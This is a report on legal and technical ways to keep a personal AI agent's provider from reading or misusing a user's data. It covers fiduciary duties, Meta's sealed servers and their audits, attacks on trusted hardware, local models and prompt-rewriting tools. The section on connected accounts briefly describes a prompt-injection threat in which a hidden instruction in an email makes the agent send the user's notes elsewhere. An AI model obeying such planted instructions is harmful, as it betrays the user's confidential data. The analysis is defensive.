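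US bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a bankrupt company has promised not to transfer personal data, it needs a court's approval for a sale that breaks the promise, and the court usually decides after an independent ombudsman has reported on the privacy risks. But the court also has to consider creditors, and the data may be the most valuable thing the company owns. The buyer of a personal agent business would get working decision models of its users, some of whom might be the buyer's own customers or suppliers.

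A solvent company can change hands without any such review of its data. Elon Musk sold X to his AI company xAI in 2025, a year after X began giving xAI its users' posts. A company's promise not to share data with other companies gives users little protection once it and the recipient have the same owner. The GDPR still applies to the new owner, but Hanneke would probably have to find out about the sale and object.

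### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed duties that would not depend on the terms a user accepted. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interests, such as a doctor, a lawyer or a trustee. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Balkin argues that some online companies stand in a similar relationship to their users. The companies know far more about their users than users know about them, users depend on their services and can't monitor what they do, and the companies invite trust. He concludes that they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

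These duties would be weaker than a doctor's. An information fiduciary could still show ads and make a profit, but it could not win people's trust and then use their data against them. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain gave the example of a navigation app that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid, while presenting the route as the best one. The agent that shows Hanneke a worse contract because it pays a higher commission does much the same.

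The main advantage of a fiduciary claim over a contract claim is that a court can generally make a disloyal fiduciary give up its profit even if the other person can't prove a loss. This would help Hanneke, who would struggle to prove which better offer she would otherwise have accepted. Showing that her provider took a secret 8% could be enough.

Directors of a US corporation already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen argue that loyalty to users would conflict with those duties if the company earns its money by collecting data and holding users' attention. They reject the comparison with doctors, whose income does not normally depend on exploiting what patients reveal. They also fear that a vague duty would make dominant companies look trustworthy and draw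 attention away from breaking them up or banning harmful business models.

Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that duties to shareholders apply only within the law. Directors can't defend pollution by arguing that it raised the share price, and a statute on loyalty to users would bind them in the same way. Some companies with shareholders, including investment advisers, already owe fiduciary duties to clients. Balkin also thinks the proposal is compatible with competition law, and accepts that it would force some companies to change how they make money.

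Balkin's legal argument is stronger than Khan and Pozen's, because a legislature can rank one duty above another, but their point about incentives is harder to answer. A company that earns more from disloyalty will interpret its duty narrowly, and a court would have to discover this before it could enforce the duty. The deterrence test therefore applies to a fiduciary duty just as it does to a privacy policy. The incentive objection is strongest against companies that depend on advertising and commissions, and much weaker against a provider that earns its money from user subscriptions.

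Lawmakers have done little to impose fiduciary duties on companies that hold personal data. Senator Brian Schatz introduced a Data Care Act in 2018 with duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality, but it did not become law. India's 2023 data protection act uses the term "data fiduciary" mostly for what the GDPR calls a controller, and it imposes no general duty of loyalty.

### Duties of loyalty for AI agents

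Balkin's fiduciary model fits personal agents better than the social networks his critics had in mind, because a personal agent acts for its user. Under the law of agency, a person who negotiates for a client already owes the client loyalty, and may not take a payment from the other side without the client's informed consent. A negotiator who takes a secret commission has to hand it over to the client.

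Software can't owe a fiduciary duty, since US agency law does not recognise a computer program as an agent. The duty would have to fall on the provider, and courts have not settled whether a company becomes its users' agent by running a program that bargains for them. Providers will probably deny in their terms that they are agents. A statute could remove the doubt by imposing the duty on anyone who offers a product that negotiates or buys for consumers.

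Researchers have started to work out what loyalty requires in practice. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues argue in *AI Loyalty* (2020) that designers should reduce conflicts of interest and disclose those that remain. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman propose that designers first establish whom the system serves and what is in those people's best interests, then build and audit the system against that standard. An auditor of Hanneke's provider could check whether the score that ranks her offers includes commission rates. Her best interests are harder to define, because she might prefer a quick contract at 10 cents to a week of haggling for 12.

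In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal will work well enough on AI agents. Incentives, monitoring and the threat of punishment depend on somebody being able to follow what the agent does, but AI agents may act too fast and in ways that are too hard to interpret. He recommends making agents' activity more visible and developing rules on who is liable for it.

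Letting a regulator see what a provider does would make a disloyal provider more likely to be caught, but it could also create another copy of the user's records. A duty of loyalty would give Hanneke a strong claim if her provider betrayed her, but the provider could still read her notes, and a valid court order could force it to disclose them.

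## Hardware-sealed servers that the provider is not supposed to be able to read

A court cannot make a provider disclose notes that the provider has no way of reading. Providers have started to offer this protection for some AI services, using servers built around a trusted execution environment. The most capable language models need more computing power than a phone has, so a server has to process Hanneke's words as readable text. The trusted execution environment is a sealed part of that server, meant to keep even the provider's own administrators from reading the text.

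Apple announced servers of this kind in 2024. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, a sealed mode for conversations with its assistant, Meta AI. Both erase a conversation's data after using it, which makes them much easier to seal than an agent that has to remember four years of negotiations.

### One message through a sealed server

Suppose Hanneke asks Incognito Chat whether 9 cents a word is a fair rate. Her message goes through a system called Private Processing. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated 20 October 2026) describes the system in enough detail to trace the message's path through it.

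1. Encrypted memory. Meta's server runs a confidential virtual machine, which is a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. An AMD processor scrambles everything it writes to the memory chips, using a key that never leaves the processor. The hypervisor, the program with which Meta manages the virtual machines on that server, can therefore see only scrambled data. Inside the processor the data is readable, because the processor has to compute on it.

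2. Measurement. As the machine starts, a small security processor computes a hash of the firmware, the core of the operating system and the startup settings. These components then check the hashes of the programs they load. A change to any of them would produce a different hash.

3. Remote attestation. This is a signed statement from hardware that tells a distant user which software is running on it. Hanneke's phone sends a random number *n*. The sealed machine creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and asks the security processor for a signed report. In simplified form, the report is

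 *R* = Sign(*m*, *v*, *H*(*K*, *n*)),

 where *m* is the measurement, *v* the version of the processor's security patches, *K* the machine's public key and *H* a hash function. The phone checks the signature against AMD's root key, which is built into WhatsApp. The random number proves that the report is new, and *K* ties it to the machine at the other end of the connection.

4. Release of the key. If every check succeeds, the phone agrees on a temporary encryption key with the sealed machine and sends the message. Meta's ordinary servers carry it but can't decrypt it. If the service stored data for Hanneke, her phone could release the key to that data at this point too.

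5. Processing. A program called the orchestrator passes the text to a language model in another sealed machine, after checking that machine's attestation in the same way. The model runs on an Nvidia graphics processor in a protected mode.

6. Deletion. The sealed machine encrypts the answer for the phone and discards the request along with the intermediate calculations. It has no database, so the phone has to send the earlier conversation again with each new message.

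Meta's engineers cannot log in to these machines. They receive counters, such as processor use, and log messages that match a list of permitted patterns. The filter is part of the measured software, so Meta cannot loosen it without changing the measurement.

### The public log and the anonymous route

Attestation lets Hanneke's phone check which software the server is running, but not whether that software keeps her messages private. If Meta alone decided which measurements the phone should accept, it could approve a version that copies her messages and use it only for her.

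A public log makes this much riskier for Meta. Before the company uses a new version, it submits the version's hash to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which timestamps and signs it. The phone accepts only software whose hash Cloudflare has signed. Meta has committed to giving eligible researchers the programs behind the entries, so a version that copied messages would leave evidence. Approval of the basic system image expires after some weeks, and a list of withdrawn versions comes out every three hours, which limits how long Meta could keep using an old version with a known flaw.

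The log allows misuse to be discovered but does not rule it out. If a release contains a security fix that Meta has agreed to keep confidential, researchers may have to wait, typically up to 90 days, for the program, while phones can already be using it. Meta keeps the language models and the standing instructions it gives them private, and outsiders see only their hashes. Hanneke can also export a record of what her phone sent and which machines processed it, but WhatsApp leaves this feature off by default.

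Anonymous routing is meant to prevent attacks on a chosen user. If Meta, or a dishonest employee, broke into one sealed server and could tell which request was Hanneke's, they could send only hers to that server. WhatsApp therefore sends the opening request through a relay run by Fastly, another infrastructure company. Fastly sees her internet address but not the content, and Meta receives the encrypted request without the address. An anonymous token proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without showing which one.

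If one server in 2,000 is compromised and each session goes to a random server, the chance that at least one of 20 sessions reaches the compromised one is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰, or about 1%. An attacker would have to compromise many servers to be reasonably sure of receiving a particular person's session. For some features, the phone connects directly to the chosen server after this opening stage, so Meta may then see the phone's internet address, but by then it can no longer choose which server the phone uses.

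Web searches are a larger exception. When the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta says it does not link queries to the user's identity, limits each one to 100 characters and allows up to five per message. That limit still leaves room for a revealing query such as "Lowest per-word rate for Dutch patent translators", which is 49 characters long. Hanneke can see the queries and switch off web search.

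### Apple, Google, Meta and Confer

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, set the pattern for the later systems. It handles requests that are too demanding for an Apple device to process itself. Apple promises to use the data only for the request, to keep none of it afterwards and to give its staff no access to it, even while they repair a fault. It also publishes the software image of every production release and lets researchers run it on a Mac.

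Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, initially for features on its Pixel phones. The next month, Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, introduced the chatbot Confer. It is the only one of the four designed to save conversations, which it encrypts with keys held on the user's devices.

| System | Sealed hardware | What outsiders can check | What it keeps between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
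| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Servers with Apple's own chips | Software image of each production release | Nothing |
| Meta Private Processing, including Incognito Chat | AMD processors and Nvidia graphics processors | Programs, for eligible researchers; models and instructions only as hashes | Nothing |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google's own AI chips, with sealed machines around them | At launch, mainly a technical description and an outside audit | Nothing |
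| Confer | Standard server hardware with sealed virtual machines | Published code that others can compile and compare | Encrypted conversations |

All four companies say that they cannot read what users send. They differ mostly in how an outsider could check this. Confer's method is the strongest on software, because anyone can compile the code and see whether the result matches the measurement. Apple's releases are also unusually open, but Apple designs the chip, the server, the operating system and the phone that does the checking. A user who distrusts Apple therefore has few independent parties to rely on.

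The security firm NCC Group reviewed Google's system before launch and similarly concluded that the risk of exposure was well contained unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose the data. This is good protection against a curious engineer, but it may not stop a provider that decides as an organisation to profit from its users' decision models.

### Sealed Mode and Incognito Chat

Théodore Christakis, whose comparison of chatbot policies found that consumers mostly have to rely on promises, proposed an alternative in March 2026. In what he calls Sealed Mode, a provider would limit its own access to a conversation through the design of the system, from the moment it collects the text. His proposal has six elements:

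- no use of the conversation for training
- no human review, except in narrow cases and with the user's consent
- personalisation that stays inside the sealed system
- no advertising signals from the content
- strict limits on how long the provider keeps the data
- encryption suited to the product

Two months later, Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, judged that Incognito Chat meets this proposal almost completely. It goes further than the proposal on personalisation, since it has none. They call the result "operator-blind processing", because Meta runs the computation without being able to read it. They acknowledge that they did not assess the quality of Meta's implementation. Their conclusion about advertising is an inference, since Meta's documents do not discuss it, but it is reasonable because an advertising system that never receives the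 text has little information to use.

Sealed hardware keeps Meta from having a readable copy of Incognito Chat conversations at any stage. By contrast, OpenAI receives ChatGPT's temporary chats in readable form, so a court could demand them until the company deletes them.

Sealed servers also benefit the provider, because lawsuits against chatbot companies often depend on what the company knew about a dangerous user. OpenAI faces such claims over Tumbler Ridge because its staff had read the conversations, whereas Meta could truthfully say that it had no way to read conversations on its sealed servers. Christakis and Swire summarise this as "no knowledge, no liability", though plaintiffs could still argue that the company should have designed better safeguards. The model can still refuse a request, and filters inside the sealed machine can block an answer, but nobody at Meta learns of this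 unless the user reports the conversation.

A seal also protects users only as long as the company offers it. On 8 May 2026, five days before the announcement, Meta withdrew the optional end-to-end encryption of Instagram's private messages, saying that few people used it. If it withdrew Incognito Chat, past conversations would remain safe because they no longer exist. But if a company withdrew the seal on an agent's accumulated memory, the user would have to move the memory or accept the new terms.

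### What is harder about sealing an agent

Incognito Chat avoids several difficult problems by keeping no history. Christakis and Swire describe that history as something users give up in exchange for confidentiality, and leave open whether Meta could add memory without regaining access. Hanneke's agent needs its notes on earlier contracts, so its designers have to solve those problems.

#### Lasting memory

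The provider would have to store her notes in encrypted form, with a key that only her devices and the sealed machine can use. This stops the provider from reading the notes but not from interfering with them. Suppose Hanneke deletes the line about 9 cents on Monday, and on Tuesday the provider's storage system returns Sunday's encrypted copy. The provider still can't read it, but her agent remembers the 9 cents again. The sealed machine therefore needs a reliable way to recognise the latest version. She also needs a way to recover her key without giving the provider a copy, in case she loses her phone.

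#### Background work

Hanneke's phone may be switched off when the agent works at three in the morning, so the sealed machine must already have her key. An attacker then has hours or days to work on a machine that holds her readable data, rather than just the time it takes to answer one message.

Updates make this harder because each new software image has a new measurement. Meta publishes a new base image for Private Processing every week, and an agent on the same schedule would need its key released to new software each time. If Hanneke's phone has to approve each key release, her agent stops whenever she is offline. If another sealed server approves it automatically, the agent keeps running, but she depends on the rules the provider wrote for that server.

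#### Routing

Private Processing can send a request to almost any server because no server holds anything about the user. But an agent with a memory has its own encrypted disk, and the provider has to know where it is. If the agent stays on one machine, an attacker knows which machine to target. If it moves to a random machine for each session, 50 sessions a day add up to 18,250 in a year, and with one machine in 2,000 compromised, it has a 99.99% chance of reaching a compromised one at least once. The sessions would also be easy to attribute to Hanneke, since the agent's data includes emails with her name on them.

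#### Connected accounts

The sealed machines behind WhatsApp's message summaries have no general internet access, and the model can't send emails or make purchases. NCC Group's auditors therefore considered manipulation of the model a minor risk, since the worst result would likely be a bad summary. Hanneke's personal agent, however, must be able to log in to her mail and write to agencies. An attacker could then hide an instruction in an incoming email to make the agent send her notes to somebody else. The program that checks outgoing messages would also have to run inside the sealed machine. Even then, the provider could see from its network traffic which services the agent contacts and when, and her mail company could still read her mail.

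The agent is also harder to repair. If it offers the wrong rate, no engineer can open its memory to find out why unless Hanneke sends the relevant part.

### Muse's Confidential VM

Meta would have to solve these problems for its planned Confidential VM, because the VM is meant to seal Muse's whole machine with keys that users manage on their own devices. Mark Zuckerberg said the company had recruited Marlinspike to design it, according to AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant*.

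The Confidential VM did not ship with Muse on 8 September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Meta unveils Muse, a personal AI agent to autonomously get things done* gave the release date as later in the year. Meta also promised to publish the design and submit it to independent audits, but AI Central noted that Meta had set no date for either. No release has been confirmed, so the product is best treated as a plan. Incognito Chat is sealed but has no memory, so it is not a substitute for a sealed version of Muse, which does have memory.

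The design will also have to cover more than the virtual machine. Punto Informatico's *Meta Muse* points out that Muse sends data out of its machine for inference (running the language model) and telemetry (technical data that a company collects about its service). If Meta sealed the machine that holds Hanneke's notes but sent those notes to an ordinary model server, the company could read them there. Meta already has much of the necessary technology, because Private Processing connects sealed machines to sealed models. The published design should show whether every model request takes that route, what telemetry leaves the machine and who can release the key while the user is asleep.

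### Two audits of Private Processing

Meta paid two security firms to examine Private Processing in 2025, before it launched the message summaries. The reports are unusually detailed, and both firms had access to code that outsiders can't see. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives Trail of Bits' results, and *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) gives NCC Group's.

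| | Hess and colleagues, Trail of Bits | Bakos Lang and colleagues, NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, plus 5 engineer-days to check fixes | 115 person-days |
| Period | February 2025, with fix reviews in April and May | First half of 2025 |
| Findings | 28, of which 8 were high-severity | 21, with the most serious rated medium |
| Outcome | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
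| Not examined | Physical attacks; Fastly's and Cloudflare's systems; AMD and Nvidia firmware | The outside companies' services; third-party code; hardware supply chains |

Trail of Bits found no sign that Meta could read user data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards. But it found several flaws that would have let an insider get around the seal. In one case, the sealed machine loaded settings after the measurement. An insider could have used them to make the machine run additional code, and the attestation would still have looked correct. The measurement also left out the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system, and false entries in them could have opened protected memory to the host. Meta now restricts the settings and includes the tables in the measurement.

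Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes another flaw. Attestation reports did not yet include the phone's random number, so an attacker who had once stolen a machine's keys could have reused its old report indefinitely. The attacker could have run a fake server anywhere, and phones would have accepted it as genuine. Phones also accepted servers' claims about their own security patches without verifying them, and the sealed machines did not check whether their graphics processors were genuine. Meta fixed all three flaws before launch.

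NCC Group's most serious findings also concerned ways around the seal. The host could have attached network connections to the sealed machine and used them to extract data. Meta could have kept running an old, vulnerable version of the software indefinitely. Meta itself also distributed the encryption keys for the anonymous route, so it could have given one person a distinctive key and recognised her requests. Trail of Bits independently found this last problem, and Fastly now distributes the keys.

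Christakis and Swire write that Meta remedied all eight of Trail of Bits' high-severity findings before launch. The audit report is less favourable. It lists six as resolved and two as only partly resolved, and those two bear directly on whether users can trust Meta:

- Outsiders cannot fully reproduce the software. Meta has published more source code and tightened its build process, but a researcher still can't compile all the code and confirm that it produces the program Meta runs.
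- Outsiders cannot verify the processors. Meta now logs the identities of the processors it uses, which would expose a chip with a publicly known stolen key. But Meta decides which chips to enrol, and nobody outside can confirm that a chip was intact when it did.

The public log also depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Trail of Bits listed this as unresolved, and Meta confirmed in its October 2026 white paper that the log is a simple list maintained by Cloudflare, without the mathematical structure that would let anyone detect a deleted entry. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users. The main deterrent to colluding with Meta is the damage to their reputations if somebody found out.

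The audits are strong evidence that Meta built a serious system and fixed most of the problems the auditors found, but weaker evidence about Incognito Chat, which Meta announced more than a year after Trail of Bits tested the code. The auditors examined a service that summarised messages with a small model, whereas Incognito Chat uses a newer model and can send searches outside the sealed servers. A Confidential VM with storage, background work and access to email would need its own audits.

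### When the suspected party owns the building

Chip makers designed these seals mainly for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider. These companies worry about a hacker or a dishonest administrator who controls the server's software, and they rely on the provider to guard the building. AMD's threat model accordingly covers attacks by the hypervisor but excludes advanced physical attacks. Relying on the provider for physical security is a problem for Hanneke, because the provider is the party she wants to keep out.

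Someone with physical access to a server can attack it in ways that a remote attacker cannot. Memory encryption protects data moving between the processor and the memory chips, but researchers have shown that equipment attached to that connection can defeat it. Such an attack may expose a user's data on that one server. It is much worse if it exposes the key the processor uses to sign attestation reports, because whoever has that key can make an unsealed computer pass the phone's checks as a sealed one.

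The table summarises the main results from 2025 and early 2026 that concern the processors in these systems.

| Result | What an attacker needs | In the makers' threat models? | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged updates to AMD processors (Google, February 2025) | Administrator control of the server | Yes | AMD issued updates |
| Battering RAM (researchers led by KU Leuven, autumn 2025) | Physical access and a device costing about $50 | No | Intel and AMD treated it as out of scope |
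| RMPocalypse (ETH Zurich, October 2025) | Control of the hypervisor | Yes | AMD issued updates |
| TEE.fail (Georgia Tech, Purdue and Synkhronix, October 2025) | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | No | AMD planned no fix; Intel and Nvidia pointed to physical security |
| StackWarp (CISPA, January 2026) | Control of the server's software | Yes | AMD issued updates |

Software attacks are serious but manageable. AMD can fix the flaw, and phones can then refuse any server without the update. StackWarp also relied on a feature that lets one processor core run two programs at once, and Meta had switched that feature off after Trail of Bits recommended stricter settings in 2025.

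TEE.fail is the most troubling result here. It extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD servers with the newer DDR5 memory, and showed that the stolen keys could undermine the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors. A software update does not remove this weakness, and the chipmakers say that whoever runs the building should keep attackers away from the machines. That is sensible for a bank that trusts its cloud provider, but it does not help a user who distrusts the company that runs the building.

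Bakos Lang and colleagues judged physical attacks a lesser concern because they require access to the machine, special tools, expert or inside knowledge, and time. The later results suggest that the tools are considerably cheaper, and the provider is the party most likely to have the access, knowledge and time. Meta relies on encrypted memory, guarded data centres and anonymous routing to limit what dishonest insiders could do on site. Encrypted memory and guarded data centres offer little protection if the company itself orders the attack.

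Physical attacks are still a poor method for quiet, large-scale misuse. People would have to install equipment in a data centre, hide it from colleagues and break the seal on many servers to reach a large share of users. Each participant could later become a witness. If the company extracted a key from just one processor, it could imitate a sealed server in software, but it would still have to get past the anonymous routing to target a particular person. Although the seal can be broken, it makes misuse much harder than looking up a note in an ordinary database, and more likely to be discovered.

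The protection is weakest for a personal agent on a known machine, where the provider could concentrate on one valuable user. Hess and colleagues recommended tamper-evident enclosures, records of who had handled each processor and, eventually, outside verification of the physical safeguards. Independent inspection of the racks would matter more for a sealed agent than for a temporary chat.

### Whom the user still has to trust

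Encryption that needs no trusted hardware would remove some of these parties, at a considerable cost in speed. With a sealed server, Hanneke depends on all of them:

- The chip maker. AMD or Nvidia must design the protection properly, guard its root keys and issue updates. Apple and Google fill much of this role themselves.
- The software author. The provider writes the program that reads her data inside the seal, and attestation confirms only that this program is running, not that it serves her interests. The provider also writes the app that performs the checks on her phone.
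- The log keeper. Cloudflare, in Meta's case, must show everyone the same list and keep every entry.
- The relay operator. Fastly must not tell Meta which requests come from whom.
- The auditors. They must be competent, see the code that actually runs and return when it changes. The provider usually pays them.
- The owner of the building. The provider must keep everyone, including its own staff, from tampering with the machines.

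## Keeping the user's model on their own device or encrypted

Hanneke depends on all these parties because her notes leave her possession in readable form. If the notes stay on her own computer, or leave it only in encrypted form, she no longer depends on most of them, but her agent will usually be weaker or slower.

### Running the whole agent at home

A fully local agent keeps the language model, the memory and the logs on the user's own machine. This is possible because some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

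The main constraint is memory. The number of bytes a model needs is roughly its number of parameters times the bits that store each one, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 27 × 4 / 8 = 13.5 gigabytes. That fits on a gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes and leaves room for Hanneke's emails. *The LLM Time Machine*, one developer's page about models for home computers, lists a model of this size from April 2026, Qwen 3.6 27B, at an estimated 22 tokens a second. At that speed, writing a 400-token email takes about 18 seconds, and a long task in which the agent writes 20,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes.

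Models can run much more slowly without a graphics card. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) ran the slightly larger Qwen3-32B on a laptop with 30 gigabytes of memory, and a response of 128 tokens (under 100 words) took close to an hour. This is close to a worst case, because they used an 8-bit version, which needs about 32 gigabytes and did not fit in memory. A 4-bit version would need half as much and should run far faster.

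Local models also lag behind hosted ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best models that run on a single top gaming card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, but a newer local model, Qwen 3.6 27B, fits the pattern. Its developer reports a score of 88% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, while Epoch AI lists 85% for GPT-5, a leading hosted model released eight months earlier. The test conditions may have differed, and a science test is a poor guide to whether an agent can work through forty emails without confusing two clients. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

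Larger open-weight models come closer. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, a gap comparable to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But Merbaum and colleagues cite an estimate that the cluster that runs Kimi K3, one of these models, costs $0.55 million to $1 million. Hanneke could rent such machines, but the rental company could read her notes unless it sealed the hardware. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts that a model running on one 32-gigabyte card will match GLM 5.2, another large open model, in roughly 18 months. That is a conference speaker's prediction, and the hosted models will presumably have improved by then too.

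The card cost less than $2,500 when Epoch AI made its comparison, not counting the rest of the computer. For $2,500, a user could buy more than ten years of a $20 monthly subscription, or 25 months of a $100 one. Electricity is extra. A machine that draws 500 watts for four hours a day uses 730 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs €219 at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. On cost alone, few people would choose this. Hanneke might, because losing even 0.6 cents a word to a misused decision model would add up to about €2,400 a year, roughly the price of the card.

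In this arrangement, the company that trained the model learns nothing from her prompts, provided that the software around the model doesn't send data back to it. Her mail company, the agencies and any search engine the agent uses still see the data they normally would. She also has to install updates, encrypt the disk, keep a backup and leave the machine running if she wants the agent to work at night.

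### Local memory with a hosted model

Many people who want to own their agent's memory also want to use the best available model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, lets them do both. It stores its notes as text files on the user's disk, and the user chooses which model to connect, often one hosted by a large provider.

With this arrangement, nobody at the provider can search Hanneke's stored memory, and she can read, edit or delete it or take it to a competitor. But the hosted model still has to receive each prompt in readable form to give a useful answer. *PROMPTPET* (Yang and Iqbal, 2026) considers this a more fundamental risk than providers' commercial incentives.

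Suppose an agency offers Hanneke 10 cents a word and she asks her agent to reply. A model that receives only the agency's email can write a polite answer, but it lacks the information to advise her whether to accept, refuse or ask for 12. That advice depends on the fact that she asks for 14 cents and would settle for 9, so the agent copies those two figures from her disk into the prompt. The prompt then contains exactly the part of her decision model that bears on this negotiation, along with the offer that makes it valuable.

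Over time, the prompts can add up to most of the file. If the memory holds 300 notes and each request retrieves five of them at random, the expected share that the provider has received after 100 requests is

1 − (1 − 5/300)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 81%.

A busy agent could send 100 requests in a few days. Retrieval is not random in practice, so the agent may never send some notes, but it will send the ones about fees repeatedly. Deleting a note locally does not delete the copies in the provider's logs.

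Writing an agent's memory can disclose more to the provider than reading it. If the agent uses a hosted model to summarise each day's conversations into notes, the provider receives all of that day's conversations. A small local model could write the notes instead, though it would probably make more mistakes.

Hanneke could also make the decision on her own device. Checking whether 10 cents is above her floor takes no advanced model, so a local program could decide to counter at 12 and use the hosted model only to phrase the email. The floor would then never appear in a prompt, but the provider could still infer it from what she does. If the provider's model helps her refuse offers of 8.5 and 8.8 cents and accept offers of 9.5 and 9.2, the provider can infer that her floor is between 8.8 and 9.2 without receiving the note.

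### Rewriting prompts before they leave

The agent can also change a prompt on the user's device before sending it. Removing names still leaves a lot of information about the user. Yang and Iqbal had a language model profile users from prompts stripped of direct identifiers, and it still recovered an average of 1.93 advertising categories per prompt. Suppose a user writes that she was recently diagnosed with depression and wants a therapist nearby. Removing her age and town doesn't hide her illness, and the request for a therapist suggests it even without the word "depression".

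PromptPET, which Yang and Iqbal presented in July 2026, tries to mislead such a profiler while keeping the answer useful. It runs on the user's computer with Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google that occupies about 9 gigabytes. The model first marks every passage that reveals something about the user, following a list of 656 data types from the advertising industry. It then scores how much each passage matters to the answer, from 0 to 1. For each passage, it chooses one of four changes:

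- Redaction deletes the passage, so "35 years old" becomes a blank.
- Abstraction makes it more general, so "depression" becomes "health".
- Replacement puts in a plausible alternative, such as Palo Alto for Mountain View.
- Noise keeps the true passage and adds a decoy. The prompt asks about a therapist and also about a dentist, and the software removes the dentist from the reply.

A language model wrote the rules for choosing among these. Over 20 rounds, the software scored the rules on sample prompts, and the model revised them using the results.

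The test used 2,182 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The prompts contained 7,911 revealing passages. GPT-4.1 stood in for the provider, answering the prompts and drawing up two profiles of each user, one from the original version and one from the changed version. The privacy score is higher the less the second profile resembles the first. The usefulness score measures how closely the final answer matches the answer to the original prompt. The table gives the average scores when the software changed every passage it had marked. The last column gives the share of prompts that scored above 0.5 on both measures.

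| Change | Privacy | Usefulness | Good on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.90 | 21.1% |
| Redaction | 0.59 | 0.63 | 39.4% |
| Replacement | 0.62 | 0.67 | 41.9% |
| Abstraction | 0.70 | 0.65 | 51.2% |
| Noise | 0.77 | 0.76 | 73.7% |
| PromptPET's learned mixture | 0.78 | 0.75 | 73.8% |

Usefulness starts at 0.90 rather than 1 because a language model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. PromptPET did much better than an earlier system that rewrites information unrelated to the task. That system scored 0.55 for privacy and 0.61 for usefulness. Most of PromptPET's failures were in privacy. In 17.5% of cases, the answer was useful but the profiler still recovered most of the profile, usually from the surrounding context.

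The learned mixture is hardly better than noise alone, since it chose noise for 84.8% of passages. This matters for Hanneke because noise leaves the true statement in the prompt. The privacy score averages the true category with the decoys, so adding decoys raises it even if the profile still contains the truth. The score is a reasonable measure of protection against an advertiser who wants a clean list of interests, but it is less reassuring against somebody who wants to know her floor and receives two candidates, 9 and 11 cents.

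Yang and Iqbal accept that a determined provider could work out which statements are real by comparing many prompts, and their tests don't cover this. They argue that such a provider could no longer call profiling a side effect of running the service. It would have to build software to defeat its users' privacy tools, which would be hard to explain to a regulator. This is a fair point, but it means the protection again depends partly on law and detection.

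PromptPET also adds a median of 11.6 seconds to each prompt, while the provider's own response takes 4.7 seconds. The delay may not bother a person who asks one sensitive question, but it would add almost six minutes to a task in which an agent calls the model 30 times.

### Splitting, disguising and multiplying requests

*P2Skill* (2026) describes a comparable system that splits a request into parts and paraphrases them on the device, then puts the personal details back into the answer. Its tests use PUPA, which contains personal information from real users, and PRISM-160, a set of synthetic prompts. A judge compares each final answer with the one the hosted model gives to the unchanged prompt. In one published example, the software successfully removes a name and restores it locally. Two others show failures with Llama 3.2 3B, the local model that leaked most on the synthetic prompts. In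 one, the software does not recognise the name as an identifier, and in the other, the paraphrase keeps the last four digits of a payment card. These examples were chosen to illustrate different outcomes, so they do not show how often leaks occur.

Under the paraphrasing instructions, the model must remove anything that identifies a person, organisation or place and "Keep everything else the same." In Hanneke's case, the 9 cents would stay in. The provider would receive a negotiation by an unnamed translator. This helps only if the provider can't tell who sent the prompt, and a prompt sent from Hanneke's own account identifies her anyway. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) includes the instructions for a similar scrubber used by OpenAnonymity, a chat service. That scrubber removes names, employers and project titles, and evens out punctuation and word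 choice to make a person's style harder to recognise, but it also keeps the intent of the request.

*LLM-Redactor* (2026) compares eight techniques of this kind. Its 1,300 test prompts contain 4,014 labelled sensitive passages for the software to catch, about three per prompt, and one group of prompts identifies people without naming them.

A more ambitious method changes the subject of the request. In *Ask Without Telling* (2026), a small local model reduces a task to a mathematical problem and then retells it as a different story before consulting a hosted model. The key for translating the advice back stays on the device. Hanneke's negotiation might become a beekeeper's attempt to sell a jar of honey for 28 crowns, with 18 as the lowest acceptable price. The provider would learn how somebody bargains but not what a translator charges. The story is needed because the structure of the mathematical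 problem can still reveal the original task. The method requires a fairly capable local model and suits questions about strategy better than requests to answer a particular email.

A decoy can also be a whole prompt. The simplest design in *SharedRequest* (2026) sends the true prompt together with several false ones and keeps only the answer to the true one. Each decoy adds the cost of another answer, so with four decoys Hanneke pays for five answers. The rest of the paper is about reducing this cost.

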